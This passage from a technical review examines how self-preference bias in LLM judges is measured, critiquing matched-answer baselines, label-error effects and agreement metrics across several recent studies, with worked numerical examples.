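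If nobody can review the answers, collecting more votes on each question can still help. If the estimate from the votes then moves towards the estimate from the answer key, noise caused part of its error. If it settles at a different value, this suggests a difference in what people value or a mistake that most voters make.

The tester can also change the judge's task. If the judge scores correctness and clarity separately, the tester can compare each score with a measure of the same quality. If self-preference disappears when the judge's question matches the quality measure, it probably came from the earlier mismatch. For the résumé study, matching the two would mean asking people which candidate looked stronger, as the judges were asked. The study would also need enough answers to include more than a handful of cases in which people preferred the human-written version.

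## Comparing the judge's own answers with matched answers from other models

A second quality measure can confirm that a judge picked the worse answer, but it can't show whether the judge would have made the same mistake if another model had written that answer. Suppose a judge believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It answers "Sydney" and then picks that over another model's "Canberra". This verdict would count as harmful whether quality was measured with an answer key or by a group of well-informed voters. But the judge would probably have picked "Sydney" whoever had written it.

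The harmful self-preference rate is especially vulnerable to this problem because the questions a judge loses tend to be hard for it. The judge may be wrong about them, or it may guess and so pick its own answer about half the time. At the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Roytburg and colleagues presented a test that aims to separate such errors from favouritism.

### How the test works

The test keeps the judge, the question and the rival's answer the same, and replaces only the judge's own answer with a matched answer from another model. The paper calls this an "evaluator quality baseline", because it shows how often the judge is wrong when neither answer is its own.

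1. Collect the questions on which the quality measure says the judge's answer lost to the rival's.
2. For each question, record the probability that the judge picks its own answer over the rival's, averaged over both orders.
3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that rival's answer. These are the matched answers.
4. Have the judge compare each matched answer with the rival's answer, and average the probabilities it gives to the matched answers.
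5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 2.
6. Run a paired t-test on these differences, which divides their mean by its standard error. The judge shows self-preference if the mean is far enough above zero.

Here is an invented example with five questions. The numbers are the probabilities that the judge gives to the losing answer.

| Question | Judge's own answer | Matched answer | Difference |
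|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The judge picks its own losing answers 62% of the time (the harmful rate) and other models' losing answers 55% of the time. The gap is 7 points with a standard error of 3.4, so the t-value is 2.06, just short of the 2.13 required by a one-sided test at the 5% level with five questions. Without pairing, the standard error would be 8.7 points, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, whoever wrote them.

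### What happened to the earlier findings

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. The first two were the answer-key study by Chen, Wei and colleagues and the panel study by Chen, Wang and colleagues. The third was the news-summary study by Panickssery and colleagues, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 now deciding which summary was better. The fourth, by Mahbub and Feng (2025), used multiple-choice questions about long texts.

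These are some of the results, in percentages. The matched rates come from subtracting the published gap from the published harmful rate.

| Dataset and judge | Picks its own losing answer | Picks a matched losing answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
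| MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| XSum news summaries, GPT-4 | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

The harmful rates are averages of probabilities, so they differ from those in the original study, which counted verdicts. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the original rate was 86.2%.

Random choices could have produced Qwen2.5-0.5B's 41.7-point bias in the panel study. In the AlpacaEval row, this judge picks losing answers almost exactly half the time, whether they are its own or other models', so it does seem to be guessing.

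On MATH500, most of the apparent self-preference disappeared. The average harmful rate across the eleven judges was 39%, and the average gap was 2 points. Seven judges had a gap below zero in the results table, compared with five in the paper's text. But Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-32B still favoured their own wrong answers, by 20 and 12 points. Those two results come from only 20 and 24 questions, and the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points.

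The results for individual rivals vary even more. When the rival was Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 99.6% and matched wrong answers 94.7%, so it missed nearly every error, whichever model made it. When the rival was Mistral Small, the two figures were 21.2% and 4.4%, so the judge rejected most wrong answers but was much more likely to accept its own.

More self-preference remained on MMLU, where seven of the eleven judges still had a significant gap. Among the Qwen judges, the gap rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest gap, at 23.3 points. The finding by Chen, Wei and colleagues that larger judges have more trouble with their own errors therefore holds on MMLU, at least for Qwen.

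The test also changes which judges look worst. On the MBPP+ coding problems, Qwen2.5-72B tied for the third-lowest harmful rate but had the largest gap. The paper's own results don't support its second example. According to the text, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest harmful rate on AlpacaEval, at 49%, and a gap of just 3.2 points. The detailed results show harmful rates of 39% to 42% against four rival models, with gaps of 5 to 15 points.

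For the news summaries, the sign reversed, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both about 20 points more likely to pick a matched losing summary than their own. They may undervalue their own work, or, in GPT-4's case, the matched summaries may have been better. GPT-4's matches came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and two summaries can both lose to a third and still differ a lot in quality. If the newer models' losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, a fair judge would also have picked them more often.

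### Reasoning before the verdict

In the original answer-key study, asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step before judging cut its harmful rate on MATH500 by about two thirds. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test, the rate fell only from 49.7% to 46.6%, and the gap doubled from 9.4 to 18.9 points. They tested five judges on three datasets and found only limited support for reasoning as a remedy, reporting that self-preference tended to rise for the Qwen judges and on MMLU.

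That description fits the uncorrected harmful rates better than the gaps. On MMLU, the harmful rate rose for four of the five judges, but the gap fell for all five, by 10 points on average. Across the three datasets, the gap fell in 11 of the 15 cases. Most of the exceptions were on MATH500, where Qwen2.5-14B's gap rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. Judged by the gap, which is the paper's own corrected measure, reasoning seems to help on MMLU and slightly on code, but may do harm on mathematics.

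Even this comparison is inexact, because the published question counts differ with and without reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B's result on MATH500 covers 24 questions without reasoning and 102 with it. A proper test would use the same questions and matched answers in both conditions.

### Are the matches close enough?

The test relies on the assumption that the matched answer is as good as the judge's own, but the quality measure shows only that both answers lost. Roytburg and colleagues checked this assumption in several ways.

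They compared each judge's win rate with the average win rate of the models that supplied its matches, and found a correlation of 0.85. The points also lay close to the line of equal win rates. This is reassuring, but the comparison includes rivals of very different strength. A weak rival loses to nearly every model, which raises both the judge's win rate and those of its matches, so some of the correlation would appear even with randomly chosen matches. A stricter check would be to calculate the correlation separately for each rival.

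Changing the number of matches per question made little difference to the average gap. Leaving out models from the judge's own family raised the gap only from 2.0 to 2.3 points. Same-family preference would cause an increase, because a judge that also favours answers from its own family will show a smaller gap when those answers serve as matches.

Two more checks narrowed the choice of matches. One kept only matched answers with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. The other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. These are the gaps in percentage points, averaged over MATH500, MBPP+ and MMLU, for seven of the eleven judges:

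| Judge | All matches | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 | −3.1 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | −5.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 | −4.1 | 3.2 |

The team says that the gap changed sign for only two judges, but it did so in the last four rows of the table. Those judges' gaps were mostly small, so the sign changes matter less than the changes in size. With the two closest models as matches, only Qwen2.5-72B still had a gap clearly above zero.

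The "all matches" column should also agree with the paper's main results, but it lists −6.8 for Gemma-2-27B, whose gaps in the main results are 1.4, 8.4 and 0.9 points on the three datasets. The average of three positive numbers can't be negative, so the team must have run these checks on different data or calculated them differently.

If the figures are right, the same-wrong-answer check is the most useful of the set because it separates self-preference from the judge's mistaken beliefs. Suppose the judge answered that Australia's capital is "Sydney" and the matched answer was "Melbourne". The judge would prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra" and reject "Melbourne" because it believes Sydney is the capital, but this would look like favouritism. If the matched answer is also "Sydney", that belief supports both equally. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B still favoured their own answers by 12 to 14 points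 under this check. The remaining preference is for their own explanation or wording, which is closer to what most people mean by self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues also argue from entropy, which measures how undecided a verdict is and is highest when the judge gives each answer a probability of 0.5. On questions the judge had lost, its entropy was similar whether it was judging its own answer or a matched answer from another model, with a correlation of 0.85. They take this as a sign that uncertainty, not authorship, drives the verdicts. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge prefers. A judge that gave its own losing answers a probability of 0.9 and matched ones 0.1 would strongly favor its own answers, yet its entropy would be the same in both cases.

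### What the 89.6% figure means

The paper's best-known number is that the test reduces measured self-preference by an average of 89.6%. This "reduction" compares two different quantities, since the starting figure is a rate and the final one is a difference between two rates. If the judge picks its own losing answers at a rate $h$ and matched ones at a rate $m$, the reduction is

$$1-\frac{h-m}{h}=\frac{m}{h}.$$

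In the invented example, the "reduction" is 0.55/0.62, or 89%, which means only that the judge picked matched losing answers 89% as often as its own. A judge that picked its own losing answers 60% of the time and other models' 40% of the time would clearly favour itself, yet its reduction would be 67%. A judge would have to spot every error in other models' answers to get a reduction of zero.

Averaging these percentages causes another problem, because a negative gap counts as a reduction of more than 100%. The reported average for MATH500 is 98.76%, but seven judges had reductions above 100%, which offset the 63% for Qwen2.5-72B.

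Roytburg and colleagues describe the number in several ways. The paper's abstract calls it a possible reduction in "measurement error", while its introduction says that uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. On the conference's website, the abstract refers to a share of "total self-preference probability mass", and the summary for general readers says that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. That last version can't be right if about half the findings remained significant. The introduction's version is the closest to correct, provided "measured self-preference" means the whole harmful rate, including errors the judge would make with anybody's answers.

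Other papers already repeat the figure, usually as "roughly 90%". The gap in percentage points is easier to interpret, and a tester should report it alongside the two rates used to calculate it.

### Label errors can still create a gap

The matched test still relies on a quality measure to decide which questions count and which answers match. Errors in that measure cancel out only if they affect the judge's answers and the matched answers equally.

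Suppose a perfect judge writes answers that truly beat the rival's 90% of the time, and the measure mislabels a random 20% of comparisons. As calculated earlier, 69% of the judge's labelled losses are really wins, so its apparent harmful rate is 69%. Now suppose the matched answers come from models that truly beat the rival 50% of the time. Of 100 such answers, the measure labels 50 as losses, and 10 of those are really wins. The judge correctly picks those 10, so its apparent harmful rate on the matched answers is 20%. The gap is 49 points, even though the judge made no mistakes and ignored authorship.

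This assumes that the label errors are independent and that the two models' wins are unrelated. Under the same assumptions, the false gap shrinks as the matched models get closer to the judge in strength:

| Matched models' true win rate | False gap with 20% label error | False gap with 5% label error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 points | 27 points |
| 70% | 32 points | 21 points |
| 80% | 19 points | 15 points |
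| 90% | 0 | 0 |

The strongest judges are the most exposed, because they win most often and few models can match them. They also had some of the largest gaps in the study. But errors in an answer key are less harmful here than they appear in the table. If the key is wrong and the judge and the matched model both gave the right answer, both answers count as losses. The judge will correctly prefer both, so the error cancels. When the two final answers are the same, an error in the key always affects both. The gaps that remained after the same-wrong-answer check are therefore unlikely to come from a faulty key.

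Panel labels offer less protection, because the panel compares each answer with the rival's separately and can mislabel one without the other. In the repeat of the panel study, agreement between pairs of panel members was only 0.60 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If wins were evenly split, a score of 0.60 would mean two members disagreed on one comparison in five. Roytburg and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the panel is sound, but they don't report the gaps calculated from each member's verdicts alone, which would have tested proxy robustness directly.

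On AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B's gap was 21.9 points against a Llama model and 32.5 against its own base version, which hasn't had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Gemma probably beats the base version most of the time, so many of its recorded losses could be mislabelled wins. Its gap was also larger against the base version on the translation and truthfulness datasets. But the other two judges tested this way showed no consistent pattern.

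### Comparing answers of equal quality

The matched test needs a label for every comparison. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to avoid human labels by looking only at pairs of answers of about equal quality, where a judge has no good reason to keep choosing its own.

Twenty models answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. Two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, which cost $77.81. The team averaged the grades and treated two answers as equal if they were within 0.25 points. They then calculated two rates for each judge:

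- The own-answer rate is the share of equal pairs in which the judge picked its own answer in both orders.
- The baseline rate comes from equal pairs written by two other models. The team names one of the answers as the target and counts how often the judge picks it in both orders.

The bias is the first rate minus the second. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest bias, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others', and three showed no clear bias. A model's average grade was a poor predictor of its bias.

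Yang and colleagues say the baseline removes the effect of general preferences for length or style. As they define it, it can't. The baseline includes every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge consistently prefers one of them, it scores one out of two, whichever it prefers and for whatever reason. If it changes its verdict with the order, it scores zero. The baseline is therefore always half the share of consistent verdicts. It corrects for a judge's tendency to reverse itself, but contains no information about its taste. (The published counts suggest that the team used a sample of these pairs, but a random sample would give the same result on average.)

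Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and never reverses itself. If its own answer is longer in 75% of equal pairs, its own-answer rate is 0.75 and its baseline is 0.50. Its measured bias of 0.25 would be the second highest in the study, even though it ignores authorship. LongCat's high score could have a similar cause, and Claude's negative score could mean that it favors a style it doesn't write in. A better baseline would measure how often the judge picks other models' answers that resemble its own in length and style.

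The method also replaces human labels with another proxy. The two graders differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin that defines an equal pair, and their grades correlated at 0.66. If their errors are independent, the average of the two grades has a reliability of about 0.79, so when one model is truly one point better than another, its answers will still be about 0.2 points better, on average, in pairs with the same grade. Shared errors would leave a larger difference. For instance, if both graders overrate Claude's answers, Claude's answer is really the worse one in many of its "equal" pairs, and a fair judge would reject it. The team says it left the graders' model families out of the test, but two of the judges were Gemma models, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini.

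To check the automatic method, three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. The team chose difficult pairs, and the experts' groups agreed with the method on 79.8% of them. This figure is respectable but hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs the experts considered equal. If they considered 75% of the pairs unequal, a method that called every pair unequal would agree with them 75% of the time.

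The results by type of task are less reliable. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model, has an overall bias of 0.124. One table lists its bias on the three main types of task as 0.34, 0.47 and 0.54, while another lists 0.86, 0.54 and 0.47. Those tasks make up 86% of the prompts, so neither set is consistent with the overall figure. The paper's suggestion that reasoning may strengthen self-preference relies on these numbers.

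The team also tried to reduce the bias of four of the judges that favoured themselves most. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly. Asking the judge to consider the five qualities one at a time reduced it by 31.5% on average, but most of that reduction came from a 69.9% fall for LongCat. Because the bias measure includes taste, the new instructions may have changed what the judges looked for instead of making them fairer to other models.

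### Removing the writing, and changing the judge

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, controlled for style by excluding the models' own writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. All ten then scored every selection from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made it. A simple program could still identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

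Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the team allowed for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that barely told the selections apart. For each quality, these two put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. A judge like that overrates its own selections whenever they are weak, as a judge that guesses does in the matched test. Chae and colleagues think their result supports the view that self-preference is largely a measurement artefact. But individual judges varied widely around that average, so some may still have favoured themselves while others did the opposite.

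In a second experiment, the judges scored selections labelled "your own selection" about 0.4 points higher than selections labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. So a judge that shows no bias when it can't see who wrote an answer may become biased when it can. However, the effect may depend on the label. When Ansari and colleagues showed their eight medical judges the names of all the models, self-preference weakened slightly, by 0.09 places in a ranking of eight answers.

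Their main design reverses the matched test by keeping the answer the same and changing the judge. On average, the eight judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Differences in answer quality can't cause this gap, because every judge ranks the same answers, but differences in judging skill can. If the other judges place a model's answers seventh on average and the model ranks at random, it will place them at 4.5 on average and appear to favour itself by 2.5 places.

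The matched test has the opposite strengths, since it holds the judge's skill constant but not the exact quality of the answers. A tester who already has several judges and their answers can run both designs on the same questions. With either design, the tester can still mistake a shared error for favouritism, because a model that overrates a treatment will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. To rule this out, the tester can limit the matched comparison to answers that recommend the same treatment.

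## Testing a judge's scores and rankings against several measures

Developers usually choose a judge by having several candidates assess the same answers and keeping the one that agrees best with a quality measure. The choice of measure can change which judge they keep and which model that judge then ranks first.

### How testers measure agreement

Suppose models X and Y answer 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. People vote for the answer they prefer, and their choice is correct on 70 questions. Judges A and B each pick the correct answer on 60 of those 70. On the other 30, where the voters preferred the wrong answer, A picks the voters' choice 24 times and B picks the correct answer 22 times.

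| | Agreement with voters | κ | Agreement with key | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 84% | 0.62 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Judge B | 68% | 0.36 | 82% | 0.64 |

Judge A does better when measured against human labels, and judge B does better when measured against correctness. The whole difference comes from the 30 questions on which the two measures conflict.

The choice of judge also affects how the models compare. Suppose the voters preferred model X to model Y on 70 questions, but each model was right on 50. Judge A could then give X 70 wins, making it look far stronger than Y, while judge B gives each model 50.

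The κ in the table is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters chose independently but each still picked each option as often as before. Judge A and the voters both pick X 70% of the time, so they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, by chance. Judge B's choices and the key are each X half the time, so they would agree on 50%. B's 82% agreement therefore gives a slightly higher κ than A's 84%. Krippendorff's α, mentioned earlier for human raters, also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters.

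Testers who care more about the order of models than about single verdicts use a rank correlation. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of items that the judge and the measure put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a judge ranks four models and reverses one of the six pairs, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's correlation compares positions in the two rankings, and Pearson's compares the scores themselves. A judge can rank models well even if it does badly on single answers. For example, a judge that picks the better answer only 60% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, will still put the models in the right order given enough questions.

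The best settings for a judge can depend on which quality it is rating. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, using ten scoring methods, and compared the results with experts' ratings. Of the ten methods, a scale from 1 to 100 matched the experts best on coherence (τ = 0.463) but worst on fluency (τ = 0.308). A scale from 1 to 10 had the best average.

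### Style against knowledge and safety

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether the models a judge scores highest are also the best by other measures. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed baseline model. For eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena. They correlated at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, although those two correlated with each other at 0.94.

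Eight models are too few to support strong conclusions from these correlations. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.42 to 0.86, and the interval for 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96.

The team's second comparison is more convincing. They combined 19 existing tests, with 152,380 items, into measures of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then compared versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, that developers had trained on different sets of example conversations:

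| Training set | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |

The Tulu version leads on all three tests, but the judge ranks it last. Its lead over UltraChat on following instructions is within the margin of error, but its lead over Magpie isn't. A developer who relied on the judge's score would pick the model that is worst at following instructions and least safe.

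A second round of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the judge's score for all three versions, and more than doubled it for Magpie, to 40.8. Knowledge scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points in all three, while safety scores rose by 0.4 to 5.0. Because the judge's score and safety rose together every time in this experiment, the abstract's claim that judges' preferences do not correlate with any of these measures is too strong.

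Feuer and colleagues think judges mostly reward style. They asked four judges to rate answers on five qualities as well as overall, and compared the ratings across models. Style correlated with the overall verdict at 0.999, correctness at 0.88 and conciseness at 0.11. But a judge that gives several marks in one reply may just repeat the same mark. Stureborg and colleagues found that when GPT-4 rated coherence and consistency together, its two marks correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the experts' marks. The 0.999 may partly reflect this repetition, in which case it is weak evidence of what caused the verdict.

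An experiment that changed the answers gives better evidence. The researchers altered one important fact in each answer from the judge's top-scoring model, which lowered the model's score by 13%. When GPT-4o-mini instead rewrote the answers in a sarcastic tone, with the facts unchanged, the score fell by 96%. The sarcasm was a larger change, since it ran through the whole answer and the error affected one fact, but 13% is still a very small drop for a major error in every answer. The experiment used one benchmark and one judge, a 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, and Feuer and colleagues warn against assuming that all judge-based benchmarks behave this way.

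### When several ratings are reasonable

Knowledge tests have right answers. Many of the things developers ask judges to rate, such as toxicity or helpfulness, don't always have one, and the usual way of collecting human labels hides this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare two ways to ask. A forced choice makes the rater pick one option. A response set lets the rater tick every option that seems reasonable. They describe how one turns into the other as

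$$O = F\,E\,\theta^*.$$

$\theta^*$ lists the share of raters who, after careful thought, would endorse each possible set of options. The matrix $E$ accounts for raters' slips of attention, and $F$ describes which option a rater picks from a set when forced to choose one. The result, $O$, is the share of forced choices that each option receives.

Suppose, in an invented example without slips, that 30% of people think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 40% would accept either. If those in the last group pick "not toxic" nine times out of ten when they have to choose, "toxic" gets 34% of the forced choices. A judge that reads the comment exactly as people do, but picks "toxic" nine times out of ten when both options fit, chooses "toxic" 66% of the time. With a cutoff at half, the human label is "not toxic" and the judge's is "toxic". The tester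 records an error, although 70% of people and 70% of the judge's readings would count "toxic" as reasonable. Another judge that reads comments worse but breaks ties as people do could score higher.

The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. This comparison treats response sets as the better record of what people think, which seems fair when a task is ambiguous. But when a question has one right answer, a rater who ticks both options may just not know which is right.

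A tester who can't collect response sets can add a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

### Criteria that a program can check, and criteria it can't

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the same judges on objective and subjective criteria. In rubric-based judging, the judge reads one answer and one criterion, such as "uses no commas", and decides whether the answer meets it. Twelve models from five families wrote answers and judged everyone's, on three benchmarks:

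- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check.
- LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each criterion is a test that the code either passes or fails.
- HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria that people wrote, some of them about tone. No program can check these, so the majority vote of five of the twelve judges served as the quality measure.

To measure self-preference, the team took the criteria that a judge's own answers had failed and calculated how often the judge approved them anyway. They divided this by the same rate for answers from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are the results for half of the judges:

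| Judge | Accuracy: IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench | Ratio: IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 97% | 86% | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 91% | 87% | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 95% | 88% | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 89% | 65% | 94% | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88% | 79% | 90% | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
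| Gemma 3 4B | 89% | 46% | 71% | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |

The twelve judges rank quite differently by accuracy on IFEval, LiveCodeBench and HealthBench. The Spearman correlation between rankings, calculated from the published figures, is −0.10 for IFEval and LiveCodeBench, 0.04 for IFEval and HealthBench, and 0.46 for LiveCodeBench and HealthBench.

Accuracy can favor a lenient judge when most criteria are met. On IFEval, the answers met about 90% of the criteria, so a judge that approved everything would be about 90% accurate. Gemma 3 4B came close to doing that, approving 96% of the criteria that answers from other model families had failed. Claude Sonnet approved only 37% of them, but its accuracy is lower than Gemma's because it also rejected many criteria that the answers had met. The order reverses under κ, which corrects for chance agreement. The published counts imply a κ near zero for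 Gemma and about 0.4 for Claude.

Another problem with the HealthBench list is that its four most accurate judges were all on the panel that decided the correct verdicts. Qwen 3 235B ranks first there but second to last on LiveCodeBench. Whenever the other four panel members split evenly, its vote decided the correct verdict, so its 94% accuracy partly reflects agreement with itself.

Qwen scored 65% on LiveCodeBench, and most of its errors were rejections of code that worked. It rejected roughly 45% of the passed tests. It approved only 8% of the tests that other families' code had failed, compared with 17% for Claude Sonnet. Qwen would be a poor judge for comparing models, but a developer who mainly wants to keep faulty code out might still prefer it.

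Self-preference results agree only partly across the benchmarks. Seven of the twelve judges have self-preference ratios on the same side of 1 on both IFEval and HealthBench. All three Gemma models, the two larger Qwen models and GPT-5 are above 1, and Claude Sonnet is below. Only Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B are significantly above 1 on both, and Qwen 3 235B's HealthBench ratio drops from 1.12 to 0.95 when the comparison includes only models of similar quality. The two Llama judges are above 1 on IFEval and LiveCodeBench but well below it on HealthBench. On all three benchmarks, self-preference among the nine open models was stronger on answers that the judge identified as its own, though the difference on IFEval was small.

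GPT-5 approved 38% of the tests its own code had failed and 1.9% of those that other families' code had failed, a ratio of 20. On HealthBench the rates were 8.3% and 5.4%, a ratio of 1.54. The coding ratio is much larger partly because its denominator is so small. GPT-5's mistakes may also be harder to spot than other models' mistakes. On tests that both GPT-5 and one strong rival had failed, the coding ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the rival.

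These comparisons change both the task and the measure, so it's unclear which one affected the results. In a cleaner test, the team rebuilt the HealthBench panel for each judge without any member of that judge's family. The ratio changed by 0.02 or less for ten judges, but it rose from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5 and from 1.00 to 1.26 for GPT-oss-120B, which moved from seventh place to second. GPT-oss-120B had been on the original panel, where its votes on its own answers helped hide its self-preference.

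The effect on scores can be large. For each judge and model, the team subtracted the panel's HealthBench score for the model from the judge's, then subtracted the judge's average difference to correct for leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by 4.6.

Poor judging doesn't fully explain Gemma's 10.9 points. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad would be most generous to the weakest models, but Gemma overrated the two Llama models, which the panel scored lowest, by only 0.5 and 1.6 points. However, four of the Llama and Qwen judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so part of the 10.9 probably comes from something in its answers that appeals to several judges.

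Rankings of judges can be more stable when the measure stays the same. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges pick the correct one of two answers to multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the best open judge was always Qwen3-235B or Llama 3.3 70B. The ranking varied more when only one answer was in English. In that setting, M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in many languages, was the most accurate open judge in English but did relatively worse in other languages.

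### What an accuracy figure can hide

Two judges can agree with people equally often and still have different biases. Suppose both match human votes on 70% of pairs, but one errs by picking longer answers and the other by picking answers with fewer citations. A model trained on the first judge's verdicts would learn to write longer answers, while one trained on the second's would learn to cite less.

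In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) measured preferences like these. They argue that accuracy alone can conceal differences in judges' preferences, but they don't report their judges' accuracy, so they haven't shown that equally accurate judges differ. Their main dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, with votes from 102 researchers. Four open models judged each pair in both orders. One of them, Skywork-Critic, is a version of Llama that its developer trained specifically to judge.

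The team used a regression to separate the effects of an answer's features. Each number is the change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of winning when its lead over the other answer on one feature grows by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark results not distinguishable from zero.

| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
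| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | 1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Length | −1.2* | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.4 | 0.0* |
| Content missing from the other answer | 4.2 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 9.2 |

Skywork shows no length bias here, but it penalises citations more than three times as heavily as people do. A tester who checked only for length bias would miss this. These results are correlations, so a judge may be responding to something that correlates with a feature such as length rather than to the feature itself.

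The same judges get different results when compared with another set of human labels. ResearchQA, the team's second dataset, has 169 usable pairs, with votes from a pool of 31 annotators with doctoral training. These annotators strongly preferred longer answers, by 21.4 points, while Llama's preference for length was about the same as before, at 9.1 points. Llama therefore overvalues length by 11 points relative to the SciArena votes but undervalues it by 12 relative to the ResearchQA votes. The second dataset is small and compares only two models, and a standard deviation of length may not mean the same thing in both datasets. But the gap between the two groups of people is too large to be sampling noise, so the measured length bias depends here on which group's votes are the standard.

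The annotators on ResearchQA also marked answers down by 10.1 points when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. None of the four judges marked these answers down significantly.

### Error, or several kinds of quality?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret results like these. One view is that each answer has a single true quality, and that measures disagree because they contain errors. The corrections for reliability described earlier all depend on this view, and Pombal and colleagues adopt it for HealthBench when they treat their panel's vote as an imperfect substitute for the true verdict. On this view, the task is to reduce the error by adding raters, fixing labels or combining measures.

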